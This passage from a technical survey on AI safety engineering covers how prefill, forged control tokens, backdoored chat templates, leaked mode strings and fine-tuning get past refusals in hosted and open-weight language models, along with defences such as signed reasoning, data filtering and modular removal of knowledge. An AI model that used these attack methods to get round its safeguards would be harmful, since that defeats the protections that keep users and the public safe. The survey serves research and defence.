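Setting effort to "low" also made Opus 4.6 more compliant, and Opus 5.5 still accepts that setting. Thinking doesn't help against every attack. In one test with malicious instructions hidden in outside data, attackers given 100 attempts succeeded 21.7% of the time with thinking on and 14.8% with it off. Anthropic's other tests of such attacks didn't show this pattern.

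Opus 5.5 also ties each thinking block, a record of its reasoning, to the model and conversation that produced it. The server encrypts these blocks and sends them to the caller, who returns them with the next request so the model can use its earlier reasoning. A signature on each block lets the server check whether the system prompt, the tools or any earlier message has changed since the model wrote the block.

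Callers can add messages at the end, but changing an earlier one causes an error unless they have asked the server to drop the affected blocks. This is the default on Opus 5.5 for accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, and it applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic's main reason is to prevent people from distilling Claude, or training another model on its output, without permission. By editing the conversation before a block, a caller could get Claude to decrypt and print its hidden reasoning. Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the most abuse of this kind there. Its developer documentation adds that nobody should be able to replay reasoning from one set of instructions under another, possibly hostile set. This is similar to the problem with prefill, because the replayed reasoning would be in Claude's voice although Claude hadn't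 produced it for those instructions.

Callers also can't replay a thinking block to every model. Opus 5.5 can read thinking blocks from Opus 5 but not from Claude Fable or Mythos models, and the server drops any block the model can't read. Anthropic says one of its existing measures against distillation is to restrict moving reasoning from advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards.

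A token sequence doesn't record who wrote it, so the signature identifies the source of the reasoning before the server builds the sequence. The model therefore never has to judge whether the reasoning is genuine. But the signature protects only the reasoning, so callers can still send ordinary assistant messages that Claude never wrote.

This causes problems for applications that edit a conversation for good reasons. Some shorten old turns to save space, some insert a reminder and delete it on the next request, and some update the time in the system prompt. Anthropic offers ways to do most of this without changing earlier messages, including reminders that expire after one turn and summaries made on its server.

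### Comparing providers

An auditor can't assume that another provider follows the same rules. Anthropic's documentation from September and early October 2026 shows that its own rules vary by model.

| What the caller sends | What Anthropic does | Models and date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An assistant message earlier in the conversation | Accepts it | Older and newer models |
| A system message after a user's turn | Accepts it, with rules on placement | From Opus 4.8, 2026 |
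| A partial assistant message at the end | Returns an error | From Claude 4.6, February 2026 |
| A non-default temperature | Returns an error | From Claude 4.7, April 2026 |
| Logit bias or a request for token probabilities, in OpenAI's format | Ignores it | No date given |
| A demand that the model call a tool | Returns an error | Fable 5.1, September 2026, and Opus 5.5 |
| A request to turn thinking off | Returns an error | Fable 5.1, September 2026, and Opus 5.5 |

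A forced tool call resembles a prefill, because the caller decides how the reply begins. In its notes on Opus 5.5, Anthropic doesn't give a reason for rejecting forced tool calls. It suggests describing in the prompt when the tool applies, which leaves the model to decide whether to call it.

The rules for the same model can differ between platforms. On Amazon Bedrock, Opus 5.5 accepts an older computer-use tool that Anthropic's own API rejects. A useful record of a provider's rules therefore needs to include the model, the platform, the date and sometimes the age of the account.

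OpenAI also accepts assistant messages that the caller invented. Its request format has fields for logit bias and token probabilities, which Anthropic's compatibility layer accepts but ignores. A field that an API accepts may therefore have no effect, and the same request could steer one company's model but not another's. For Google, Mistral or a company that hosts open-weight models, the auditor has to check each row of the table against that provider's current documentation.

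Software defaults also affect what callers can write, particularly with small hosts. A service built on Hugging Face's text-generation pipeline may accept prefills, and one built on vLLM 0.11.0 may accept typed markers as control tokens, even if the host never decided to allow either.

### When the hosted model has public weights

Keeping the names of control tokens secret may not stop callers from influencing them. In *MetaBreak*, Zhu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) distinguish between proprietary models, whose templates aren't public, and hosted open-weight models, whose templates anyone can read. They conclude that callers can't write special tokens directly in a proprietary chatbot, but that an API with role-labelled messages still lets them influence those tokens indirectly.

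For an open-weight model, the tokenizer files list the special tokens and their IDs, and the template shows where each one belongs. A caller can also download the same model and study how it responds to each token without sending the host any suspicious requests. If the model is too large to run at home, a smaller one from the same family may use the same template.

A host can still use secrecy to protect what it adds. If it fine-tunes an open-weight model to respond to a secret mode string, the public files won't contain it, but the original refusal, turn and reasoning markers remain public. On a host that offers raw completion for gpt-oss, a caller who has read OpenAI's documentation can write text in the reasoning channel and present it as the model's own. Opus 5.5's signatures are meant to stop callers from replaying reasoning in a changed conversation, but a host that accepts one unsigned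 string has no signature to check.

The protection then has to come from what the server rejects. A host can publish every marker's name and still prevent callers from writing the reserved ones if it encodes content separately and rejects prefills, raw strings and token IDs supplied by callers.

These restrictions are worth having even though an attacker could run the model elsewhere. Many attackers can't afford the hardware for the largest models. Others, such as someone who writes a malicious web page, want to influence an application that other people use, and downloading the weights wouldn't give them access to the application's tools or data.

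## What changes when the weights are published

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the model themselves, give it any list of token IDs, edit or replace the chat template, and choose how the decoder picks each token. The model still responds to control tokens as it was trained to, but the software that kept callers from writing them stays on the developer's server. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes downstream users' freedom to modify a model however they like as the defining challenge of open-weight safety.

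### Which protections survive the download

| Protection on a hosted service | What happens to it after download |
| --- | --- |
| Secret token names | The tokenizer files list the names, and the IDs work even without names |
| Separate encoding of typed text | Remains available, but whoever runs the model can skip it |
| System prompt written by the server | The downloader writes the system prompt |
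| Secret mode string | The files don't contain the string, but the weights still respond to it |
| Refusal threshold and limits on logit bias | The downloader sets both |
| Safe Beam Search | The downloader can use an ordinary decoder |
| Red-flag readings, filters on inputs and replies | The downloader can leave them out |
| Bans on prefills, raw text and token IDs | No server is there to enforce them |
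| Refusals trained into the weights | Survive until someone alters the model |
| Knowledge that the model never learned | Stays missing until someone supplies it |

Only the last two protections are in the weights. The others work only if whoever runs the model chooses to use them, as many will. For example, a company that builds a service on an open-weight model still has good reason to encode web pages separately from the template. These measures can still protect the person running the model from everyone else, but they can't restrain that person. Token Inoculation, which assumes a closed API, and Safe Beam Search both rely on a provider that users can't overrule.

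The developer also loses the chance to correct a mistake. Anthropic could end prefilling on its newer models by changing what its server accepts. According to the International AI Safety Report, as quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, nobody can roll back all existing copies of a model once its weights are public.

A secret mode string still offers some protection once the weights are published, but anyone who has them can guess strings on their own hardware, where no host can detect the attempts. The eight-character strings used by Si and colleagues have about 2.8 trillion possible values. At an assumed 10,000 guesses a second, trying them all would take about nine years on one machine, or about a month on a hundred. Sixteen random characters would make this search infeasible. Length therefore matters more for published weights than for a hosted API, where the string is more likely to leak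 than to be guessed. Si and colleagues avoided this risk by withholding the model with the negative mode.

### Deleting a token's name

If a developer trains a model with a safety-relevant token and then leaves it out of the published tokenizer, people can't type the token, but anyone running the model can still put its ID directly into the input. The network receives token IDs and looks up each one's vector in a table with one row per ID. Deleting the token's name from the tokenizer doesn't remove its row or change what the later layers learned to do when the token appears.

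An unnamed ID isn't well hidden either. The markers in gpt-oss have IDs just above 200,000, so its vocabulary is roughly that size, which is about 14 million times smaller than the set of possible eight-character strings. An auditor should therefore count the IDs that the weights accept as well as the names that the tokenizer lists. (An unnamed ID isn't suspicious in itself, because developers often leave spare ones in the vocabulary.)

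The developer could go further and delete the token's row or overwrite it with noise. Then no ID would produce the trained vector, and casual users would probably lose access to the behaviour. But the row provides only the signal, and the download would still include the layers that process it. In Lee and colleagues' model, those layers contain the hazardous facts and the tendency to state them.

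According to a 2023 account by Samyak Jain and others, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath, and a little more fine-tuning can revive them. If this also holds for control tokens, deleting the row removes one switch but leaves everything it controlled. No one seems to have published a test of a release with the row deleted, so it's hard to say how much work it would take to revive those abilities.

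### Whether an exposed token adds any risk

One could object that none of this matters much, because people can already remove refusals from open-weight models, so a respond token gives a downloader nothing new.

Good evidence supports the objection. Arditi and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that refusal in the chat models they tested depended on one direction in the internal activations. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing that direction largely eliminated their ability to refuse, while adding it made them refuse harmless instructions too. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found several such directions, which produce different styles of refusal, but changing any of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused.

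Most people don't need to remove a model's refusals themselves, because they can download a model without them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 models without the usual refusals among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total, although one person can account for many downloads. The number of new such models rose from 42 to 872 between April 2023 and March 2025. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the 11,598 as unsuitable for some audiences.

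*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 12,360 repositories connected with removing safety guardrails. Of these, 3,471 held original altered models and 8,164 held compressed redistributions. It also found 1,643 application repositories that integrate such a model, recommend one or use one by default. Altered copies were already public for nine of the ten base models studied in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026).

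The usual reply, that altering a model takes money and skill, is weak for popular models because one skilled person can do the work and everyone else can download the result. It is stronger for a new model that nobody has altered yet, or for one so large that few people can alter it. It is stronger still for people who never have the weights.

| Who wants the harmful output | What they can do without the token | What an exposed token adds |
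| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone able to alter weights | Remove the refusals | Little, unless the token opens a trained unsafe mode |
| Someone able only to download and run models | Use an altered copy, if one exists | Access on the day of release, with the official copy |
| A caller of a host that runs the official weights | Try different wordings | The token's full effect, if the host lets callers write it |
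| The author of a web page that the model reads | Hide instructions in the page | Possibly the same effect, if the tokenizer recognises the token there |

The objection says nothing about the last two people, because altered copies elsewhere don't change the weights on the host's machines.

The objection also assumes that the token only removes refusals, but Si and colleagues' negative string selects a mode deliberately trained to be unsafe. That mode is much less safe than the original Qwen3-8B, but Si and colleagues didn't test a copy of Qwen3-8B that has lost its refusals, which would be the right comparison for this argument. Extra training on harmful answers probably makes the negative mode less safe than such a copy, but how much less is unknown.

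The objection applies better to Lee and colleagues' token, because the token only restores roughly the answers of the original model, which is already public. Publishing the trained version would therefore add little to what people can download today. This would not hold for a developer who had never published the original model's weights.

### When someone else has edited the template

People who download a model can also be attacked through its chat template, a small program that runs on every request and usually comes with open-weight models. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when someone alters that program and passes the model on.

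GGUF is a format that packs the weights, the tokenizer settings and the template into a single file. Developers typically publish full-size weights, and volunteers turn these into compressed GGUF files that run on cheaper hardware. Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories in April 2026. Users often judge these files by their download counts, because the files have no signature linking them to the original developer.

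In the threat model, the attacker takes a legitimate file, changes its template but not its weights, and uploads the result. The attacker doesn't alter the training data and has no access to the victim's computer. The victim, a developer or company, downloads the file and assumes the template is the original. The altered template behaves exactly like the original unless a user's message contains a chosen phrase, in which case it adds hidden instructions to the model's input.

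Fogel and colleagues tested eighteen models from seven families on four inference engines. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% when the phrase was present. In another test, the models inserted web addresses chosen by the attacker more than 80% of the time. The researchers measured no loss of quality when the phrase was absent, so a company that tried the file on its usual examples would find nothing wrong.

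Success rates for agents, measured over 3,868 test episodes on two benchmarks, varied more and depended heavily on the model. On AgentDojo, the rate was 69% for gpt-oss-20b, 61% for an eight-billion-parameter Mistral model and 19% for Qwen3-8B, and it never exceeded 0.8% without the phrase. Fogel and colleagues attribute Qwen's low rate to its reasoning interfering with carrying out the task, not to refusals. On the other benchmark, one defence cut the Mistral model's rate from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks.

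Encoding messages separately from the template doesn't help against this attack, because it guards only against malicious text in the messages, and here the malicious text is in the template. A filter on user messages also fails, because the hidden instructions never pass through it. An altered template could presumably also write a respond token or a mode string, since templates normally write control tokens.

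Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered files to Hugging Face and later removed them. The platform's security scans flagged none of the files. The scans look for malware and unsafe code, and an altered template can work without either. Running the template in a sandbox doesn't solve this, because a sandbox stops a program from harming the computer but doesn't check the text the program writes.

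A company can compare the template in a downloaded file with the one in the developer's own repository. This check takes almost no effort and would catch the alterations in the study. But it also flags every harmless change, and many organisations customise their templates, so Fogel and colleagues consider it impractical for a whole platform. An operator that doesn't need a custom template can load the official one instead of the bundled one.

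For platforms, they propose scanning templates for combinations of features that harmless ones rarely have. The scan would have flagged both altered files in their evaluation, but an attacker who expected it could disguise the change. They informed Hugging Face and the developers of LM Studio, a program for running models locally, and neither had committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

A list of approved templates might work better than pattern matching. The 180,000 repositories contained only 3,130 distinct templates, which is few enough for people to review, and a newly altered template wouldn't match anything on the list. For the longer term, Fogel and colleagues propose verified provenance, a cryptographic record of who made each part of the file. Some ordinary software is already distributed with such records.

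They also used the template as a defense. Adding safety instructions to both the template and the system prompt raised refusals of malicious prompts by 12.5% on average, with no refusals on a harmless test set. This protects a service from its users, but a user who downloads the file can delete the instructions.

### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold information it has learned. If the model never learned the hazardous facts, no control token can release them. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

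Their filter has two stages. The first searches each document for terms that another model had extracted from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. If a document contains at least two of these terms, a small classifier determines whether to drop it. Over 90% of the documents never reach the classifier, which helps keep filtering below 1% of the training compute. A stricter version skips the classifier and drops everything the term search catches, about 8% of the main training documents.

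The filtered models scored around chance on hazardous biology questions that came without a list of possible answers. Their scores in unrelated subjects didn't noticeably drop. O'Brien and colleagues then simulated an attacker who holds the weights by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject, which took about 17 hours on two high-end GPUs. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

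They also compared filtering with circuit breaking, which disrupts a trained model's internal processing of hazardous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but gave the filtered models no knowledge of the missing subject. Honest users often fine-tune open-weight models, so they could remove a safeguard like circuit breaking by accident.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using facts that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, and the filtered models did well on them when given a scientific abstract containing each answer. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied abstracts together. The researchers add that a person who can already find the right passage may not gain much from a model that repeats it.

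Dropping whole documents also discards harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a substitute for hazardous knowledge, because models of up to 1.8 billion parameters learn too little about real hazards to measure. In one version, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but it isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a special placeholder token replaces them. Writing this placeholder in a prompt presumably unlocks nothing, because the model was never trained on the medical text it replaced.

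They express the effect as lost compute. On medical text, their largest model with placeholders performed like an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of about 30. An attacker needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens to restore the placeholder model to the unfiltered level of medical performance as to restore a model treated with RMU, the erasure method that Lee and colleagues also compared. Restoring the model trained on filtered documents took 1.5 times as many tokens as restoring the RMU model.

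### Training against a subject during pretraining

Filtering only withholds examples. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also train the model to predict medical text badly while the rest of its pretraining continues. They remove the most medical documents, which make up 20% of the training tokens, and keep the most medical quarter of these for a second purpose. Leaving aside the details of the optimiser, ordinary training changes the parameters θ by

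θ ← θ − η ∇L(retained text)

where L is the prediction error and η the step size. After every 50 of these steps, DETER takes one step in the opposite direction on the medical text:

θ ← θ + cη ∇L(medical text)

The first kind of step reduces the error on everything except medicine, and the second increases the error on medicine. The factor c sets the strength of the suppression. It was 5 for most models and 3 for the largest.

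The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to bring each model back to an unfiltered model's error on such papers.

| Model size | Document filtering | Token filtering | RMU after filtering | DETER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

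For the largest model, DETER required 20.36 times as much fine-tuning as document filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size. General prediction error hardly changed, though performance on biology, the subject closest to medicine, got somewhat worse.

The barrier is still low in absolute terms. The 2.09 million tokens are about 1.5 million words, or 0.010% of the model's pretraining data, and every method in the table eventually failed. When tested on medical questions rather than medical text, DETER was no better than token filtering by the end of the longest attacks. Glarou and Jaggi caution that their results may not extend to genuinely hazardous subjects or to larger models.

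Document filtering failed here after only 0.10 million tokens, which is hard to reconcile with O'Brien and colleagues' 305 million. The tests used different criteria. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the model predicted medical papers as well as a small unfiltered model, which itself had little medical knowledge, and part of that ability may be familiarity with how medical papers are written. O'Brien and colleagues tested a much larger model on factual questions. A model probably regains low prediction error on text sooner than it regains a body of facts, but the gap between the results is too wide to treat either number as the strength of filtering in general.

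### Parts that the developer can keep

Filtering gives everyone the same reduced model, including the vaccine researchers who need the missing knowledge. A developer could train a second model for them, but that would be expensive. Two methods from 2026 put the knowledge in a separate part of one model, so the developer can remove it before publication.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add small modules to each layer of the network, one for each sensitive subject. Their method is called GRAM. A layer's output is the sum

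h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

where E₁ is the main part of the layer, the other Eᵢ are the modules, and each mᵢ is 1 if the part is on and 0 if it is off. During training, text on virology always updates the virology module but changes the main network only some of the time. Most of the subject therefore ends up in the module. Setting its mᵢ to 0 turns the subject off, and deleting the module means that the published files don't contain it.

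Roland and colleagues used modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp in models with 800 million parameters. One training run produced five versions: one with no modules and four with one module each. These performed similarly to five separately filtered models, using a fifth of the training compute. The modules can also be combined, giving 2⁴ = 16 possible versions. Removing modules remained about as effective as filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

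GRAM even beat filtering when half the training text had no subject labels. In that case, filtered models did as well on the removed subjects as a normal model with 85% of its training, while GRAM did only as well as one with 60%. A filter misses unlabelled virology text, which then teaches the whole model, whereas in GRAM much of what that text teaches seems to collect in the virology module.

The attack in these tests used only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning per subject, and Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the knowledge. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot.

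A developer has to choose GRAM before pretraining. REX, which Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, works on existing mixture-of-experts models. The layers of such a model contain many small networks, or experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. REX adds eight experts to every layer, copied from those that are more active on hazardous text than on ordinary text. In further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts and ordinary text updates only the old ones, which moves the hazardous knowledge into the new experts. The developer then removes the new experts and uses a light version of RMU to clean up what remains.

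The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio, where guessing would score 25%. The fine-tuning in the last two rows used 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions.

| Stage | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts removed | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| New experts removed, then cleanup | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Fine-tuned with the experts put back, then removed again | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
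| Fine-tuned without the experts | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |

Putting the experts back after the cleanup raised Qwen3.5's accuracy from 32.4% to 80.8%, so the developer can serve nearly the full model to authorised users. The public version did slightly worse than the original on general knowledge, scoring 77.2% on MMLU compared with 82.4%. Much of the loss was in biology and health.

Jin and colleagues emphasise the fourth row, where accuracy rises only to 42.8% for Qwen3.5. But only the developer can fine-tune that way, because the public doesn't have the removed experts. The last row shows the situation of someone who downloads the model. There, Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 returned almost exactly to their scores before the cleanup. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to have undone the cleanup and left only the effect of removing the experts, although Gemma 4 kept more of the benefit.

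The remaining effect is still useful. After the same fine-tuning, a Qwen3.5 treated with RMU alone scored 78.3%, about 15 points more than the version without its experts. The fine-tuning data contained no life-science material, so a downloader who added some would probably recover more than the last row shows.

### Behind a token or out of the model

Lee and colleagues deliberately keep hazardous knowledge in the model because they think it helps the model refuse more selectively. If they are right, a developer who filters that knowledge out of the training data will end up with a model that refuses more harmless questions.

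A result from Rathi and Radford seems to contradict this. They trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer other requests. The model with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and hardly ever refused anything else. Results were similar when the model had to write a single refusal token instead of a sentence, so a developer can combine a refusal token with filtered data. The model trained with document filtering refused almost as many ordinary requests as medical questions.

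The two groups set different tasks, however. A model that has never seen medicine can fairly easily tell it from everything else, because the words are unfamiliar. Lee and colleagues wanted their model to refuse a dangerous virology question and answer a harmless one that uses much the same words. On a comparable task, telling text on neurology from text on infectious disease, Rathi and Radford's filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one. So knowing a subject may well help a model make fine distinctions within it, even if the model doesn't need that knowledge to refuse the whole subject. A direct comparison on the same questions would be more informative than either experiment.

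Filtering also works better for some harms than others. Rathi and Radford discuss earlier work on toxic language, which found that models were harder to teach how to respond to it if they had seen less of it in training. A model learns the words used in insults from other text anyway, so filtering out insults doesn't cleanly remove its knowledge of them.

How much precision is worth depends on who holds the weights. Let q be the chance that someone with a hazardous question can write the token. With Lee and colleagues' results for the chat template, that person's expected accuracy on WMDP-Bio is

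80.4% × q + 10.1% × (1 − q)

On a closed API with a q of 1%, the accuracy is 10.8%, and the provider gets selective refusals with little downside. For a downloader who knows the token, q is 1 and the accuracy is 80.4%, so the refusals mostly affect people who never intended to get around them.

A closed provider can also filter the training data and still serve experts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a version connected to a database of the missing knowledge, since filtered models can use facts in the prompt. This ability is a weakness in an open-weight model because anyone can connect it to any database.

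If a developer runs a hosted service and also publishes the weights, a control token is a poor way to separate what hosted users can do from what people who download the weights can do, because both groups use the same parameters. With GRAM or REX, the developer can keep the experts or modules on the server. But only REX can be applied to a model that has finished pretraining, and current evidence suggests that ordinary fine-tuning can still recover much of the hazardous knowledge from its public version.

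## Design choices that limit the harm of an exposed token

A developer can limit what a control token does once it is exposed. This matters because anyone who has the weights can use the token, and even a careful host may leave users a way to write it. The developer makes most of the relevant choices before training, starting with whether to train the token at all.

### Whether the switch belongs in the model

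A developer who wants some customers to get answers that the public doesn't can put both behaviours in one set of weights and use a control token in the input to select between them. In *SudoLM* (2024), for example, the model answers from public knowledge unless the user's input contains a secret key, which also unlocks privileged knowledge. The developer has only one model to run, but anyone who has the key can get the privileged answers.

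*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) reviews several such password schemes and finds that someone who can fine-tune the model can defeat each of them by training it to show the locked behaviour without the key. According to earlier work it cites, a small number of examples is enough. On a closed API, this weakness matters only if the host offers fine-tuning.

A separate checkpoint (a second set of trained weights) avoids both problems. If the server chooses the checkpoint by account, a request from the public never reaches the permissive weights, whatever its text contains. The developer has to store, serve and test two models. An adapter, a small set of extra weights loaded on top of a shared model, reduces that work.

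An adapter still needs something to select it. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026), a learned token opens exactly one adapter, so anyone who obtains a leaked token can open that adapter. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) allows the system to detect the user's role from a key in the prompt, but it also allows the service layer to supply the role, so the caller's text does not determine it.

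A host can add an external classifier, a separate model that reads the request and the reply. This leaves the main model unchanged, and the host can relax the classifier for particular accounts. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested two classifiers on conversations in which the assistant had already written 500 tokens of a harmful answer. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 91% to 95% of them, depending on the dataset, and IBM's Granite Guardian caught 96% to nearly 100%. Llama Guard also flagged 13.2% of the harmless questions in MMLU. Such classifiers usually judge the finished reply, so a host that streams its output may already have delivered the harmful part.

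Account permissions control who gets a behaviour but don't produce it, so the host has to combine them with a checkpoint, an adapter or a classifier setting that does. Their advantage is that the host can revoke a permission in seconds.

A token is still a sensible choice if the behaviours it switches between differ only mildly, as with refusal rates for matters of opinion, or if the model has to write the signal itself. If a behaviour would do serious harm if an unauthorised user triggered it, separate weights selected by account are safer.

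### Direction: with the token and without it

A developer who does train a token can choose whether it removes caution or adds it. Let h₁ be the rate of harmful answers when the token is present and h₀ the rate when it's absent. An attacker who controls the token will pick whichever is higher, so the worst case is

max(h₀, h₁)

A cautious token is a safer design than a permissive one only if the model is already acceptable without it. In an invented example, a model gives harmful answers to 5% of hostile requests by default. If a permissive token raises that rate to 60%, an attacker who can write the token gets the 60% rate. If a cautious token instead lowers the rate to 1%, an attacker who removes it only brings the rate back to 5%. But if the default rate is 60% and the developer relies on a cautious token to lower it to 5%, removing the token gives the attacker the same 60% rate as the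 permissive token did.

*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* has a safe default of this kind. An absent or invalid token selects an adapter that hides or removes personal data, so if a server omits the token by mistake, it reveals too little personal data rather than too much. Developers should test invalid tokens separately from absent ones, because Si and colleagues' model was slightly less safe with a random string than with none.

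A stranger who writes a cautious token can also do some harm, because the model may then refuse harmless requests, as happened with Lee and colleagues' misplaced token. Most services would prefer needless refusals to harmful answers, but the refusals are still a reason to keep the token out of documents and tool results.

Some permissive tokens are never needed in production, so the host can reject them everywhere, including in the operator's own prompts. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes one example, a quarantine token that ties misaligned behaviour to a special mode so that the model doesn't carry the behaviour into ordinary use. Researchers can still turn the mode on to study it.

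### Position, and training on misplaced tokens

In training, the quarantine token appears only in the system prompt, while Lee and colleagues' token came directly before a hazardous answer. The developer should choose a position that callers can't write to. The system prompt is a good choice for a chatbot whose operator writes all of it, but a poor one for an API whose customers write their own. The start of the reply works only if the host rejects prefills.

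Training at one position doesn't determine what the token does at others. The developer could teach the model to ignore it there by adding examples in which the token appears in a user's message, a document, a tool result or the middle of a reply. For a mode token b, question x and intended answer y_b, the loss would be

L = −log p(y_b | x, b in its place) − λ log p(y₀ | x, b out of place)

where y₀ is the answer the model gives when there is no token, and λ sets the weight of the added examples. Using y₀ as the target, and not a refusal, matters. If the developer trained the model to refuse whenever it saw a misplaced token, anyone could block a harmless answer by inserting one.

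StruQ's training is similar, since it teaches a model to ignore misplaced instructions. But nobody seems to have tested this loss on a safety-relevant token, so it remains a proposal.

The model might also learn the wrong rule. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* cites earlier work in which a model fine-tuned to separate roles learned shortcuts based on position. A model could learn that the token counts near the start of the input, when the developer meant it to count inside the system message. The added examples should therefore include very short system messages followed by a misplaced token, and long ones with the token near the end.

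They should include other reserved tokens as well. Zhan and colleagues gave the markers in a forged turn the vector of a different reserved token. The attack still worked 96.1% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, down from 98.2% with the original markers, and its success rate rose slightly on Qwen3-8B. Those were structural tokens, but a model might confuse safety-relevant tokens in the same way.

### Replacing a token after a leak

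A host can replace a dedicated token's leaked name or ID without any training, because the layers that respond to the token receive only its vector. If the name leaks, the host can change it in the tokenizer, and the old name becomes ordinary text. If the ID leaks to callers who can send IDs, the host can move the vector to another row of the embedding table and overwrite the old row. If the model writes the token itself, the host must also move the corresponding row of the output layer. This follows from how the network reads its input, but there seems to be no published account of a host doing it after a leak.

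Zhan and colleagues' experiments support the reasoning but also show its limits. On Llama 3.1 8B, giving each forged marker the vector of the nearest ordinary token worked as well as using the marker's own vector, with a success rate of 98.4%. Using the average of the vectors for the marker's text pieces had a success rate of only 58.4%. So the effect depends on the vector at that position and not on the ID. But an ordinary token with a similar vector can have the same effect, and renaming the marker doesn't change that token.

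Even when the server encoded markers as ordinary text, an attacker who searched for substitutes for them recovered most of the original success rate.

| Model | No defence | Encoded as text, six fixed substitutes | Encoded as text, searched substitutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |

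On every model except Qwen3-8B, the best substitute was an ordinary token with a similar vector. Before release, a developer could check whether any ordinary token has a vector close to that of the safety-relevant token and test whether it has the same effect.

A secret string of ordinary tokens is harder to replace. *K-OTG* uses ordinary strings so that its keys don't appear in the tokenizer files, which hides them well. But the host can't rename such a string without changing how the model reads other text. Replacing it takes more training, both to teach the model the new string and to disable the old one, which will otherwise still work.

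A model may learn a new dedicated token quickly. *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources* (2025) reports retraining the last 19 tokens of a vocabulary as special tokens. After a few training steps, the model began to recognise the new structure and had essentially lost the tokens' earlier meaning. Those tokens were structural and had little earlier training, so a well-established mode might take longer to remove. The developers reused existing tokens partly because they consider the spare reserved tokens in many open models an injection risk. A host that keeps spare tokens for renaming should block them in message content too.

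The simplest way to protect a secret string is never to give it to users. If the server inserts the string after checking the account, a user can leak only an account credential, which the host can revoke.

### Refusals that last beyond the opening

The respond token is dangerous because it replaces the model's decision to refuse. In many chat models, a few ordinary words can have the same effect, because safety training mainly changed the first few tokens of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) calls this problem shallow safety alignment.

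Researchers compared chat models with their base models and measured how much their predictions differed at each token of a harmful answer. The predictions differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less afterwards. The chat version of Llama 2 7B began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful requests in their benchmark. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of these requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". Teaching a model to begin its replies this way is therefore nearly enough to make it look safe.

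The probability of a harmful answer h with first token h₁ is

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(rest of h | x, h₁)

Training can bring the product close to zero by reducing only the first factor. A caller who writes h₁ removes that factor, just as forcing the respond token removes the model's choice. The remaining factor may be close to one.

One remedy is to train the model on refusals that start in the middle of a harmful answer. Researchers tried this with 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. They trained the model to refuse immediately half the time, and otherwise to refuse after the first k tokens of the harmful answer, with k drawn at random from 1 to 100. They also mixed in ordinary instructions to keep the model useful, and its win rate against a reference model fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

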